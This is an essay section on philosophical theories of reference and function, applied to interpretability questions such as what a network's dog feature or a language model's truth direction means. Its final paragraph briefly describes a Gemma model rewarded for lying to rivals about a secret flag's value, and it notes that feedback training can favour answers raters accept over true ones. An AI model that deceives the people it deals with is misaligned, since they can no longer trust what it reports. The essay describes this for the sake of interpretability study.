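Inflationists think that reference has an underlying nature, which deflationists deny, and causation is the most obvious candidate for it. Dogs activate feature F17 and cats do not, and this would be true even if nobody had ever labelled F17. Lewis defended causal constraints in general against Putnam's complaint that they were "just more theory", but he left open which causal relation matters. Philosophers have looked at the history of a word's use to explain the reference of names, and at the information a state carries about its causes to explain the reference of mental states.

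### The history of a name

On an older view, a name refers to whatever fits the description a speaker associates with it. Saul Kripke objected that speakers often know too little for that. Someone who has only overheard the name "Feynman", and knows at most that Feynman was a physicist, can still ask "Who is Feynman?", and her question is about him and not some other physicist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the theory that Kripke and others proposed instead, in which somebody first names a thing, typically while looking at it. Later speakers borrow the name's reference from people who already use it, in a chain that leads back to the naming, and they need not know who is in the chain.

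Putnam extended the idea to words for kinds of things. In his 1975 thought experiment, a liquid on a distant planet looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. When a woman on Earth and her double on that planet say "water", each refers to the liquid around her, even though there is no difference in their thinking. If features work the same way, two image networks with identical weights could have features that represent different things, because one learned from photographs of dogs and the other from photographs of robots that look exactly like dogs. Researchers could discover this difference from a record of where the photographs came from, but not by measuring the activations.

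The theory of names does not transfer easily to F17, since nobody introduced F17 by naming a dog and no speaker passed it on. Even for words, a causal chain is not enough to fix reference. If a person calls the hedgehog in her garden "Napoleon", the chain behind the name leads back to the French general, but she is referring to the hedgehog. Kripke attributed this to her intention to give the name a new use, and a feature has no such intentions.

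### Information and the disjunction problem

Fred Dretske's *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) gives an account of information that does not depend on speakers. A state carries the information that something is a horse if the probability that it is a horse is 1 given the state and the receiver's background knowledge, but lower given that knowledge alone. Smoke, for example, carries information about fire. If meaning consists in carrying information, a learned neural feature could have meaning too.

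Suppose a state becomes active on 100 occasions, 95 times because of a horse and five times because of a cow at night. Given the state, the probability of a horse is 0.95, so the state does not carry the information that a horse is present. The probability of "a horse or a cow at night" is 1, so on this account the state means "horse or cow at night", and the five activations caused by cows are not mistakes. Anything else that activates the state also becomes part of its meaning, so the state can never be wrong. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, raise it against claims that large models come to represent reality in the same way. Those claims rest on finding that different models treat the same pairs of inputs as similar, which does not show what any state is about.

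Relaxing the required probability from 1 to 0.9 does not help much. "Horse" now qualifies, but so do "mammal" and "animal", which are at least as probable. What the state means would also depend on which animals are nearby. If more cows moved in and caused 15 of every 100 activations, the probability of a horse would fall to 0.85, and the same state would stop meaning "horse".

*Use and usability* (2026), a paper on concepts of representation across several disciplines, gives another example. A person wearing prism glasses that flip her view reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states depend on the scene as closely as before, so they carry as much information about it, even though we would naturally say that they misrepresent where the object is. The same is true of the truth probe that ranked false negated sentences above true ones in the early layers of a language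 model. Its AUROC of 0 is as informative as an AUROC of 1, so information alone cannot establish that its answers are wrong.

Transformers lose no information about their input, at least at the start of training, so the state of a whole layer determines the entire text. Given that state, the probability that the text contains the word "dog", or has an even number of letters, is always 0 or 1. The layer therefore carries information about every property of the text. The alignment maps in Sutter and colleagues' theorem rely on this complete information, so an informational constraint would not exclude them.

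Dretske's remedy was to let a learning period fix a state's content. While a teacher corrects a learner, the state comes to respond only to horses, and if a cow later activates it, that is an error. Fodor replied that nothing marks the point at which learning stops, and that a cow encountered at night during the learning period would also have activated the state.

The first of these objections is less serious for neural networks, because engineers decide when to stop changing the weights. The second still applies in full, since the classifier that mistook snowy fields for wolves would also have done so in the later stages of training. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) also finds a difficulty with the learning step, which is that a system must already have much of the causal organisation that learning was meant to explain before it can learn to respond to what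 a state indicates.

### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's remedy starts from the thought that mistakes depend on correct uses in a way that correct uses do not depend on mistakes. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) and *A Theory of Content* (1990), he proposed roughly that a state means "horse" under these conditions:

- Horses tend to activate the state.
- If horses did not tend to activate it, cows at night would not either.
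- If cows at night did not tend to activate it, horses still would.

For example, a network feature could score how closely an outline matches a horse's and activate when the score is above 0.7. Horses score 1.0 and cows at night score 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.9 stops the feature from activating for cows but not for horses. Raising it far enough to stop the feature from activating for horses also stops it for cows. The feature's response to cows therefore depends on its response to horses, but not the reverse, so the feature means "horse".

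However, the verdict depends on how one breaks the connection. A researcher could instead add a unit that silences the feature whenever the score is above 0.9. Horses would then no longer activate it, but cows at night still would. A defender of Fodor can say that this change is more contrived than moving a threshold, which seems right, but the theory then needs some way to rank changes to a network by how simple or natural they are. Researchers who try to restrict alignment maps face a similar choice.

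Asymmetric dependence does give a clear answer about the wolf classifier, where a deflationist saw a choice between translations. Suppose that one of the classifier's features is active on wolves in snow and on empty snowy fields, but not on wolves on grass. If snow stopped activating the feature, wolves in snow would stop activating it too. If wolves made no difference to the feature, snow would still activate it. The feature therefore means "snow", and any error comes later in the network.

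Critics have found several kinds of counterexamples to Fodor's conditions. In one kind, something produces a state without depending on the state's usual cause. A drug or an electrode might make someone think of horses, and would have the same effect on the same brain tissue if horses had never activated it. Researchers routinely do the same to networks when they overwrite a feature's activation. Fodor's conditions then imply that the independent cause is part of the state's content, or that the state has no content. The obvious repair is to count only causes that reach the feature through the network's inputs, which is easier to state for a network than for a brain.

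A second complaint is that the dependence needs explaining. Cows at night activate the state because the animal takes them for horses, but "takes them for horses" already attributes a content. Fodor answered that the dependence only has to hold, whatever explains it. That answer avoids this circularity, but it gives little guidance on how to find out whether the dependence holds in a particular system.

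### The distance problem

The most damaging counterexamples come from the distance problem, which concerns the length of the causal chain. A horse reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image activates the state. The state depends on all three, so Landau and Keren ask why its content should be the horse and not the reflected light or the retinal image.

Asymmetric dependence seems to give the state the wrong meaning. If horses stopped producing horse-like images, such images would still activate the state, but if the images stopped activating it, horses would stop activating it too. The state's connection to horses thus depends on its connection to the images, and not the other way round, so the state should mean "horse-like image". Fodor replied that the connection doesn't depend on any single image. Horses look different from every angle and in every light, and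 if any one image stopped activating the state, horses would still activate it through others. The list of images is endless, and the only thing they have in common is the horse.

This reply is weaker for an image network. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of such images is therefore very large but finite, and the network's weights determine exactly the set *S* of images that activate F17. The table gives three labels for F17, one for each of three links in the chain, and what each implies about two awkward photographs.

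| Link | Label for F17 | Active on a plush dog | Silent on a dog in thick fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| The animal | dog | mistake | mistake |
| The light reaching the camera | dog-shaped pattern of light | correct | correct |
| The image file | image in *S* | correct | correct |

The closer the link in the causal chain is to F17, the fewer mistakes F17 makes, and under the last label it cannot make any. Fodor could object that *S* is a long list rather than a real kind, but this objection relies on naturalness, which causation does not provide.

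### Dogs behind the text

Tokens are the nearest causes of a text-only language model's activations, and dogs enter the causal chain only because they affected the people who wrote the text. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask whether a model's internal vectors can nevertheless be about the world, independently of how anyone interprets them. They retell a story by Bender and Koller (2020) that suggests the vectors cannot. Two castaways on neighbouring islands send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers both castaways itself. Its answers may make sense to them, but it has never come across a coconut, and it seems to mean nothing by the signals for "coconut".

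*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023) uses the causal theory of names to argue that language models' words can refer. In its example, a man called Luke learns the name of the mathematician Peano from a single false sentence. He can still use "Peano" to refer to Peano, because the word has the right history in the community he got it from. If Luke needs neither experience of Peano nor accurate information about him, a model's lack of experience should not stop its words from referring either. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) extends the argument to n-gram models, which choose each word according to which words followed the last few in a body of text. A causal chain connects the words they produce to the original text, much as one connects a photocopy to the page, and this gives the words a derivative reference.

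The word "dog" on a photocopy refers to dogs, but nothing inside the photocopier represents dogs. So even if a model's output is full of words that refer, this establishes little about its features and leaves open what F17 means.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument covers internal states as well as words. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts are still about it because they learned about it from others. On this view, a language model is another link in the chain of testimony. Coelho Mollo and Millière also imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a model that learns to predict these recordings. That model would have a much richer record of the world, but it would not be in direct contact with the world either, so the problem is not specific to text. Text preserves a good deal of information about the world. They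 cite Liétard and colleagues (2021), who found that language models' representations of cities and countries predicted the places' GPS coordinates better than chance.

The uranium example shows that a single representation can get its content entirely through other people, but not that all of a system's representations can. Someone who hears about uranium has already handled metals and stones, and she can use that experience to understand what she is told. In a blog post written after their paper appeared in a journal, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that language models differ substantially from the biological case because they depend completely on human intermediaries.

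Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, bases an objection on that difference (the journal issue is dated 2023, but the article responds to a 2025 version of the paper). A child who learns the word "cat" has usually met cats already, so the word attaches to an existing connection. A language model has only "inherited ancestry", a causal link that belongs to the people who produced and rated its text. Cojocariu then treats connection to the world as something organisms achieve through experience. A causal theorist has no reason to accept this stronger claim, and Luke, who never met Peano, is a problem for it. But no human case resembles a language model's complete dependence on intermediaries, and this weaker point leaves the analogy with testimony suggestive but inconclusive.

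The same word can refer to different things, as "Napoleon" can refer to the general or the hedgehog. *The outputs of LLMs are meaningless* argues that only the speaker's intentions settle which, and that language models have no suitable intentions. A defender of the causal chain can answer that the surrounding text usually shows which Napoleon is meant, and that a model's activations differ accordingly. But this shows only that the model can distinguish the two cases, and the hedgehog case arose because a word can be causally connected to one thing and used to refer to another.

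Even if the causal chain from dogs reaches into the model, we still need to determine which internal state inherits the reference. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, thinks the debate has neglected this question. Rhee accepts that language models may refer derivatively, through language, but holds that the inherited relations are spread over many numbers, may overlap with others, and become available only through computation in context. This makes it harder to identify one direction or dictionary element that refers to dogs. The causal chain does not help, since it leads equally to every state that the word "dog" affects.

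### Cappelen and Dever's proposal

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, argue that the content of an AI system's states depends largely on its surroundings and history, and that researchers look for it in the wrong place. Similarly, a banknote is worth ten dollars because of what people do with it, which no examination of its molecules would reveal. This is a form of externalism, the family of views that includes Kripke's and Putnam's. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that learns from millions of old cases to imitate the credit scores given by human assessors. When it gives a woman called Lucie a score of 550 and her bank refuses her a mortgage, she asks what makes the number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The same program could have learned to estimate political affiliation from other data, so the weights alone are unlikely to provide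 the answer, and Cappelen and Dever start from the system's causal history.

They also think that existing theories are modelled too closely on people. Humans connect words to things through the namings and conversations Kripke describes, but another kind of system might do it differently. They therefore strip the human details from a theory while keeping enough of it to say something definite. They also combine theories that usually compete, using Kripke's to explain the predicate "high risk", Gareth Evans's account of names to explain the reference to Lucie, and functions to explain what joins the two into a statement.

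Since one can abstract from a theory in many ways, they need a principle for choosing, which they adapt from Timothy Williamson. Suppose Alex believes he can read character from faces. He looks at Bea and says "She is F, G and H", naming character traits that Bea lacks. Unknown to him, Ceres, a woman in New Zealand, has all three. An interpretation that made as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible would have "she" refer to Ceres, but he obviously means Bea. Williamson explains this by proposing that interpretation should maximise knowledge instead. Alex knows that Bea is in front of him, because he sees her, and he knows nothing about Ceres. Knowledge therefore depends on causal channels in a way that true belief need not.

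Cappelen and Dever instead recommend the theory of content that gives the most knowledge to the interpreter, on the grounds that people attribute contents to AI systems in order to learn something. Although they do not discuss this advantage, their proposal offers a way out of the distance problem. If F17 means "dog", a researcher can learn from its activity that a dog was in front of the camera, whereas if it means "image in *S*", she can learn only about a file she already has.

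The principle is less helpful with the disjunction problem. Reading the earlier state as "horse" gives the interpreter 95 true beliefs and five false ones, and it is debatable whether beliefs from a source that confuses horses with cows amount to knowledge. Reading it as "horse or cow at night" gives her a hundred beliefs that are safer but less specific. To choose, she would need a way to weigh the amount of knowledge against how specific it is.

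The principle also brings the interpreter's interests into the theory. Cappelen and Dever accept this, and say that artificial systems interpreting one another might reasonably use a different principle. An inflationist can accept it too if the interests only select which causal relation to call "reference", and the relation itself holds regardless of them. But then two groups with different interests could use the word for two different relations without either being wrong. Cappelen and Dever apply their proposal to explicit outputs, such as Lucie's score, and leave internal states for later work.

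### Which mappings survive

A causal constraint excludes permuted schemes, such as one that labels F17 "cat". It also excludes the probe that reproduces 1,001 coin tosses, since the tosses did not influence the activations and the two had no common cause.

The causal constraint does not exclude labels whose causes always occur together, such as "dog" and "undetached dog part". It also admits parasite features, because the subject's gender helps cause a state's position on the spurious diagonal. The model does not use the diagonal to represent gender, but studying those causes cannot reveal this. Nor does the constraint require the content to have a human name. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that language models have "alien" contents, which divide up the world differently from human concepts.

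The rival labels for the truth direction, "true", "widely believed" and "likely to appear in text", name links in a single causal chain. The Earth goes round the Sun, and this fact, through centuries of observation, caused people to believe it. Their belief caused them to write it, and their writing makes the sentence likely to appear in text. Choosing among the labels is therefore another case of the distance problem.

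Asymmetric dependence again favours the nearer link. If a model had learned only from writers who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth, its truth direction would presumably be active on that statement. The direction's connection to the facts thus depends on its connection to what people believe, so it should mean "widely believed". But if the same writers had all agreed to publish the opposite of what they believed, the direction would presumably have followed the text, which by the same reasoning favours "likely to appear".

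This argument may prove too much, since it also seems to apply to people. Most people learned from others that the Earth goes round the Sun, and would have believed the opposite in the Middle Ages, yet their belief is about the Earth, not about what others say. So either the argument is unsound for both people and models, or people have something that models may lack, such as ways of checking testimony against the world, that connects their beliefs to the facts.

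Arithmetic makes the causal chain harder to trace, even for someone who reads the direction as "true". Truth probes also work on statements such as 7 × 6 = 42, but the number 42 has no effect on anyone, so it is unclear how that fact could cause a belief or a sentence. Cappelen and Dever's principle would best support "true" where writers mostly know what they are talking about, because a researcher who reads the direction that way then gains their knowledge. On popular falsehoods, that reading would mislead her, but she would learn something by reading the direction as "widely believed".

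## Theories that fix content by function and use

Causal theories have trouble with error, because anything that activates a feature arguably belongs to its content. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) compares a thermometer with a rock in the sun. Both carry information about the temperature because both warm up with their surroundings, but only the thermometer has the function of showing the temperature, so only it can be wrong. But a thermometer gets its function from the people who make and read it, and an inflationary theory of reference needs functions that do not depend on anyone's interpretation. Teleosemantics traces such functions to a history of selection.

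### Functions and malfunctions

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed an influential version of this view in 1984. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a forum dialogue between a philosopher and an AI alignment researcher ("interp" is short for interpretability), illustrates it with the example of the heart. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts kept them alive by pumping blood. The noise did not help them survive, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a by-product. A heart that stops still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it malfunctioning.

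On this view, misrepresentation is a kind of malfunction, which gives an answer to the disjunction problem. Take the state that was active 95 times because of a horse and five times because of a cow at night. If animals have this state because it helped their ancestors deal with horses, it means "horse", and the five activations caused by cows are mistakes. Meaning no longer depends on the percentages, so a state could mean "predator" even if predators caused only 10 of every 100 activations, as long as those ten explain why the animals that had the state survived. Coelho Mollo and Millière give a real example from the primary visual cortex, where selection favoured certain neurons because their activity correlates with edges in the scene. Such a neuron misrepresents the scene when it fires without an edge or fails to fire when there is one.

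One commenter on the dialogue objected that if none of an animal's ancestors ever saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. But nothing selected against the noise of the heart either, and making noise still isn't the heart's function. The commenter's other point is harder to answer. The animal has never met this particular horse or this particular cow before, so its responses to both are side effects of earlier successes. We can call one response correct and the other a mistake only if we describe those successes as successes with horses, not with things that look like horses.

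### The frog's detector

The standard example of this difficulty is the frog. In 1959, Jerome Lettvin and colleagues described cells in the frog's eye that respond to small dark objects moving across its view. A frog snaps at such objects and so catches flies, but it also snaps at a passing lead pellet. The table lists three labels for these cells and what each implies about four situations.

| Situation | Detector | "Fly" | "Small dark moving thing" | "Food" |
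|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fly passes | active | correct | correct | correct |
| An edible beetle passes | active | mistake | correct | correct |
| A pellet passes | active | mistake | correct | mistake |
| A freshly killed fly lies still | silent | mistake | correct | mistake |

More recordings would not show which label is right, because the labels differ only on when the detector should be active, not on when it is. Fodor argued that the history of selection does not settle the question either. Where frogs evolved, small dark moving things were usually flies, and flies were food, so frogs that snapped at small dark moving things were usually also snapping at flies and at food. Selection would therefore have favoured the same frogs whichever label is right.

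Millikan fixes a state's content by its consumer, the mechanisms that use it. The detector makes the frog snap, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when they caught something nourishing, so the detector means "food". Karen Neander looks to the producer, the mechanism that generates the state. On her view, as *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) summarises it, a perceptual state has content if its job is to respond reliably to something in the animal's surroundings. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and motion, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has nothing wrong with its eyes, so the detector means "small dark moving thing".

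Each theory gives a definite answer, so the indeterminacy now lies in the choice between them. A full explanation of why frogs have the detector mentions both that it responded to small dark moving things and that these things were food. The history doesn't determine which of these facts fixes the content. The neurons in the visual cortex raise the same problem. *Use and usability* points out that their activity could stand for an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects, or a small piece of texture.

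### Training as selection

Neural networks have no evolutionary history, but training changes their weights to lower the loss, which measures how far their outputs are from the desired ones. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* compares this to natural selection. Weights that reduce errors tend to persist, as do traits that help animals survive, so a weight configuration gets its function by helping to lower the loss. The analogy is imperfect because natural selection favours some individuals over others, while training repeatedly adjusts a single network. But Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes that people also select among whole models, since less successful ones soon fall out of use.

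The loss depends only on the network's outputs for the training examples, so it is the same for any two contents that lead to the same outputs there. Suppose a classifier is trained on 50 photographs of wolves in snow and 50 of dogs on grass. It gives the answer "wolf" a probability of 0.9 when one of its features is active and 0.1 otherwise. The loss for each photograph is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. This is −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, on every photograph, whether the feature responds to wolves or to snow.

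If one photograph of a wolf on grass is added, the feature that responds to wolves still has an average loss of 0.105. The feature that responds to snow has a loss of −ln 0.1, or about 2.30, on the new photograph, which raises its average to 0.127. Training would then favour the wolf feature. So a training history can rule out a rival feature, but only if the two give different losses on some training example.

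Suppose the classifier never saw the extra photograph, learned to respond to snow, and then labels an empty snowy field as a wolf. Different versions of teleosemantics locate the error in different parts of the network. The later layers turn the feature's activity into the answer "wolf", which lowered the loss only when the photograph showed a wolf. On Millikan's approach, the feature therefore means "wolf" and misrepresents the field. On Neander's, it means "snow" (or perhaps "white ground") and represents the field correctly, and the error is in the later layers. The deflationist treated these as two translations of the same facts, and appealing to function has not shown that they differ in any further way.

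The feature could also mean "photograph labelled 'wolf'", because training compares the network's answer with the label, not with the animal. If someone had labelled three of the dogs as wolves, a feature that reproduced those errors would have lowered the loss more than one that detected only wolves. "Photograph labelled 'wolf'" therefore describes what training rewarded at least as well as "wolf" does. One could reply that the trainers wanted a wolf detector, but the feature's function would then come from their intentions, as a thermometer's does.

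It is also unclear which parts of a network have functions of their own. Another commenter on the dialogue doubted that training puts pressure on any particular component, since a network could recognise objects perfectly with components like "horse or night cow or submarine", provided there were enough of them. Suppose one feature is active for horses and cows at night, and another for horses and submarines. A later unit that requires both to be active detects horses without error. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the loss, so it does act on components. But here it rewarded the combination, and neither feature has the content "horse". A dictionary element from a sparse autoencoder is even further removed from the network's training, because the autoencoder has its own objective. If an element for cats is also active on raccoons, the network's own cat detector may wrongly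 respond to raccoons, or the autoencoder may have distorted an accurate detector.

Harding notes that language models first learn to predict text and are then tuned with a different objective. A feature could therefore gain one function in the first stage and another in the second. Harding also notes that it is unclear whether what models pick up from a prompt counts as learning in the relevant sense.

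### Shea's task functions

The philosopher Nicholas Shea relies less on evolution and more on how a system works. In his view, many explanations in cognitive science appeal to internal states that interact with one another and stand in exploitable relations to the world, in the service of a task function. A task function is an outcome that the system produces across a range of conditions and that natural selection or learning has stabilised. An exploitable relation is one that the system could use to perform the task. It can be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a correspondence in structure, as between a map and a city.

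A state then represents the thing whose exploitable relation to it explains the system's success directly, without relying on a further relation. For example, the frog's detector correlates with both food and small dark moving things. The correlation with food directly explains why snapping keeps the frog alive, while the correlation with small dark moving things explains it only given that such things are usually food. This seems to favour "food" as the detector's content. For the same reason, it favours "wolf" over "snow" for the classifier, since the answer "wolf" was right because there was a wolf in the photograph.

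A correlation is exploitable only if it holds for a single underlying reason rather than by accident, and Harding takes a probe's success on held-out examples as evidence that it does. This requirement excludes the probe that reproduces 1,001 coin tosses, but not "undetached wolf part", because undetached parts accompany wolves reliably and for a single reason, and a classifier's success depends on them as directly as on wolves.

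### Harding's three criteria

Harding turns conditions that many philosophers accept into tests for neural networks, rather than proposing a new theory of content. A pattern of activations represents a property of the inputs, relative to a task, if it meets three criteria.

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property.
- **Use.** The system uses that information to perform the task.
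- **Misrepresentation.** The activations could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property for some input.

A researcher tests the first criterion by checking whether a probe can predict the property on held-out inputs. To test the second, she changes the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about the property, leaves them otherwise the same, and checks whether the network gets worse at the task. This is difficult in practice because the same activations carry information about many properties at once.

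The use criterion counts against mappings that earlier tests accepted, such as BERT's part-of-speech probe and the supposed carry variable in Llama, because removing the information that either one identifies hardly affected the model's performance.

Harding illustrates the third criterion with a hypothetical case in which BERT, judging whether sentences are grammatical, wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A researcher suggests that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb. On Harding's account, an activation misrepresents a property if it leads the rest of the network to treat the input as having that property when it does not. One could test the suggestion by changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun and seeing whether BERT then accepts the sentence.

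A mechanism that works as it always did can still produce errors if its inputs change, as when a classifier trained on wolves in snow labels an empty snowy field "wolf". Harding notes that theories like Neander's usually do not count such cases as misrepresentation.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two criteria and rejects the third. He argues that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. If a map of Toronto shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly, a driver who stays on the highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost. The examples are convincing on that point, but they do not count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that misrepresentation be possible, because the bad map misrepresents most of the city whether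 or not anyone drives there.

Harding's criteria help decide whether a network represents a given property, but they are less useful for choosing between candidate properties. "Wolf" and "snow" both meet the first two criteria on the training photographs. The third requires a standard of correctness. Harding supplies one by stipulating the task and the labels, so that she doesn't have to explain how a network's states come to be about the world. But a researcher who stipulated a task of sorting snowy photographs from grassy ones would get "snow" as the content of the same feature, so an inflationist can't accept her approach as a full account of content.

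### Content inherited from an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and colleagues propose that a network's state gets its content from its role in an algorithm that the network implements. In the task with two pairs, the algorithm has a variable for whether the two faces match. Assuming the inputs already stand for faces and the output for "yes" or "no", the variable's place in the algorithm gives it the content "the two faces match". The variable carries that information, and later steps use it. The variable can also be wrong, since someone could set it to "no" when both faces are smiling. The part of the network that corresponds to the variable inherits its content.

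This works well if the network implements the algorithm exactly, but such a network makes no mistakes unless someone intervenes. Geiger and colleagues therefore consider a network that implements the algorithm almost perfectly. Suppose ten shapes make 100 ordered pairs, and the network treats a circle and an ellipse as a match in either order. An algorithm that checks for "same shape" agrees with the network on 98 pairs, while one that checks for "same shape, or a circle and an ellipse" agrees on all 100. By their own definition, the network strictly implements only the second algorithm, but under that algorithm it never misrepresents anything.

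This is the disjunction problem again, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge it. They say that for states like these, the possibility of misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring some algorithms to others that may be more accurate. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may be preferred because it leads to better predictions, or because a larger system treats the network's response as an error and pushes the network towards that algorithm.

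The first reason is not enough. "Same shape" with two errors describes the same behaviour as "same shape, or a circle and an ellipse" with no errors. They differ only in whether the two exceptions count as mistakes. If someone adds an eleventh shape, both algorithms make the same predictions about every new pair, so the simpler one predicts the new pairs no better, and the other still does better on the old pairs.

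A preference for simple algorithms can even lead to an interpretation on which the network never errs. The network may confuse the circle and the ellipse because it checks whether shapes look nearly alike. If no other two of the ten shapes are similar, a "nearly alike" algorithm also matches the network's answers on all 100 pairs. It is about as simple as "same shape", and it correctly predicts that the network will match a square with a slightly squashed square, so a preference for simple and predictive algorithms favors it.

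The second reason is better because it supplies a standard from outside the algorithm. If the training data paired a circle with an ellipse, and the right answers depended on their being different, confusing them raised the loss. Training therefore pushed the network towards "same shape", even though the network never got there. This reason for preferring the less accurate algorithm rests on the function that training gave the network and has little to do with simplicity. The reason disappears if the pair never occurred in training and nobody corrects the network afterwards.

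*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* sets a stricter standard, requiring that the system's own organisation register the failure, not just an outside observer. The program that computes the loss is not part of the trained network, so a network in use would not meet this standard. But natural selection is not part of the frog either, so a theory on which selection fixes the contents of a frog's representations gives little reason to rule out the loss for being external.

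### A network without a history

If error depends on training, an untrained network should be unable to make errors. Philosophers discuss this using Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact duplicate of a man created by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. In the version for networks, someone sets every weight at random and happens to get the exact weights of a trained classifier with the dog feature F17. The table shows what several theories imply about F17 in the accidental network.

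| Theory | Content of F17 in the accidental network |
|---|---|
| Millikan's and Neander's teleosemantics | none, because no selection produced it |
| Shea's task functions | none at first, but some once feedback has stabilised the network's successes |
| Fodor's asymmetric dependence | the same as in the trained network, because the same inputs would activate it |
| Role in an algorithm | the same, because the weights implement the same algorithms |
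| Deflationary translation | the same, because the same translations are good ones |

Cappelen and Dever describe the lack of content as an arguably bad result for teleosemantics. It is especially awkward for interpretability researchers. If they had the two networks as files, any experiment on the activations would give identical results, and the label "dog" would predict F17's behaviour equally well in both. If only one F17 has content, that content does not help to explain what the network does next.

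Landau and Keren think Shea's theory makes the problem less serious for AI, because learning can provide functions without evolution. But Shea's answer fits a network with fixed weights less well than it fits Swampman, who starts to learn as soon as he meets people. The accidental network learns nothing from being used. People might keep it because it sorts photographs well, which could count as a kind of selection, but they would be selecting the whole network for its answers, without considering F17.

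A defender of historical theories can say that the accidental network lacks something important. The trained network's history explains why F17 is active when there is a dog, whereas in the accidental network this is a coincidence. Shea argues that selection and learning explain why systems that invite representational explanations arise systematically in nature. This difference is real, but it concerns where F17 came from. The network's present structure is enough to explain what F17 does, though calling any of F17's activations a mistake seems to require something more.

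One commenter on the dialogue suggested that later corrections could determine content instead. Suppose someone says "I saw a horse", and a friend replies that it was a cow, because it had horns. If the correction stops the first person's horse detector from responding to cows at night, the earlier response was a malfunction. The accidental network could then make mistakes, provided that somebody later trains it. However, what F17 means today would depend on whether anyone fine-tunes the network next year, and two identical networks could differ in content because someone later fine-tunes only one of them.

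### Error as bad prediction

Another reply to the dialogue defines error by what a system predicts, without reference to purposes. If someone's horse neuron activates when they see a cow at night, then on this proposal the activation is a mistake if and only if it causes them to make bad predictions, such as about what they will see when they point a flashlight at the animal. If they expect brown fur and black and white patches with equal probability, the neuron may mean "horse or cow at night". But if they confidently expect a horse and see a cow, they were wrong.

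This account applies to the accidental network as well as the trained one, and researchers can test it by observing what the rest of the network does when a feature is active. The commenter also thought that purposes could not explain mistakes about things that do not affect survival, such as confusing a star with a comet. That complaint is less persuasive, because selection can favour a general ability to learn, and in Millikan's theory such an ability can give functions to new states.

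But the account works only for confident predictions. Suppose the state that is active for 95 horses and five cows leads to a prediction of "horse" with 95% probability. Each cow is a surprise, but the prediction is as good as the state allows. By this standard, the state means something like "probably a horse, possibly a cow", and none of the five activations is a mistake. They would be mistakes if the system were more confident than it should be. Overconfidence is a matter of degree, so the boundary between "horse" and "horse or cow at night" will be vague.

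Predictions must also have contents of their own, since we cannot say that someone expected a horse without knowing what their expectation was about. This is easier for a language model, because its predictions concern the next token, and anyone can compare the predicted token with the actual one. The account therefore makes it easy to identify errors about tokens, but errors about things like dogs are hard to find. The philosopher in the dialogue similarly argues that a model that continues a text with "the Earth is flat" may be predicting that text very well, and so has made no mistake by the standard of prediction.

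### The truth direction and its training history

During pretraining, a language model is trained only to predict text, so the loss favours true continuations only insofar as people write them. Suppose that 80 of every 100 texts on the subject claim that people use only ten per cent of their brains, and the other 20 deny it. A model that gives the myth a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of about 0.50. A model that gives it a probability of 0.2, which is closer to the truth, has an average loss of about 1.33. In this case training favours a direction that tracks what the text is likely to say, even when that is false.

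Truth can still help explain why the direction was useful. Accurate writers on geography and accurate writers on arithmetic have little in common apart from their accuracy, so a direction that helps predict both would be useful because of that accuracy. On Millikan's approach, one could say that the direction lowered the loss because the statements were true, as snapping helped the frog because the flies were food. On Neander's approach, the direction responds to signs of a reliable source. The choice between "true" and "likely to appear in text" as labels for the direction is like the choice between "food" and "small dark moving thing" in the frog's case.

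Later training may add a function that involves the world more directly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the higher-rated ones, is especially important for connecting a model's states to the world. If raters reward accurate answers, states that help produce them acquire the function of tracking facts. But raters reward what they believe, including falsehoods such as the myth about brains, so training favours what raters accept over what is true when the two differ. Arithmetic is a better case because a program can check whether a model's answer to 7 × 6 is 42. Reward then depends on the right answer, and a function-based theory does not need the number 42 to cause anything.

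Rewards can also distinguish labels that a probe's training data does not. In the game with the secret flag, the Gemma model earned rewards for giving rivals the wrong value, so the rewards distinguished "the true value" from "the answer the task prescribes". The rewards favoured a state that determines the prescribed answer, which matches the behaviour of the probe fitted on ally trials. They also favoured some state that records the flag's true value, since the model needs that value to lie about it.

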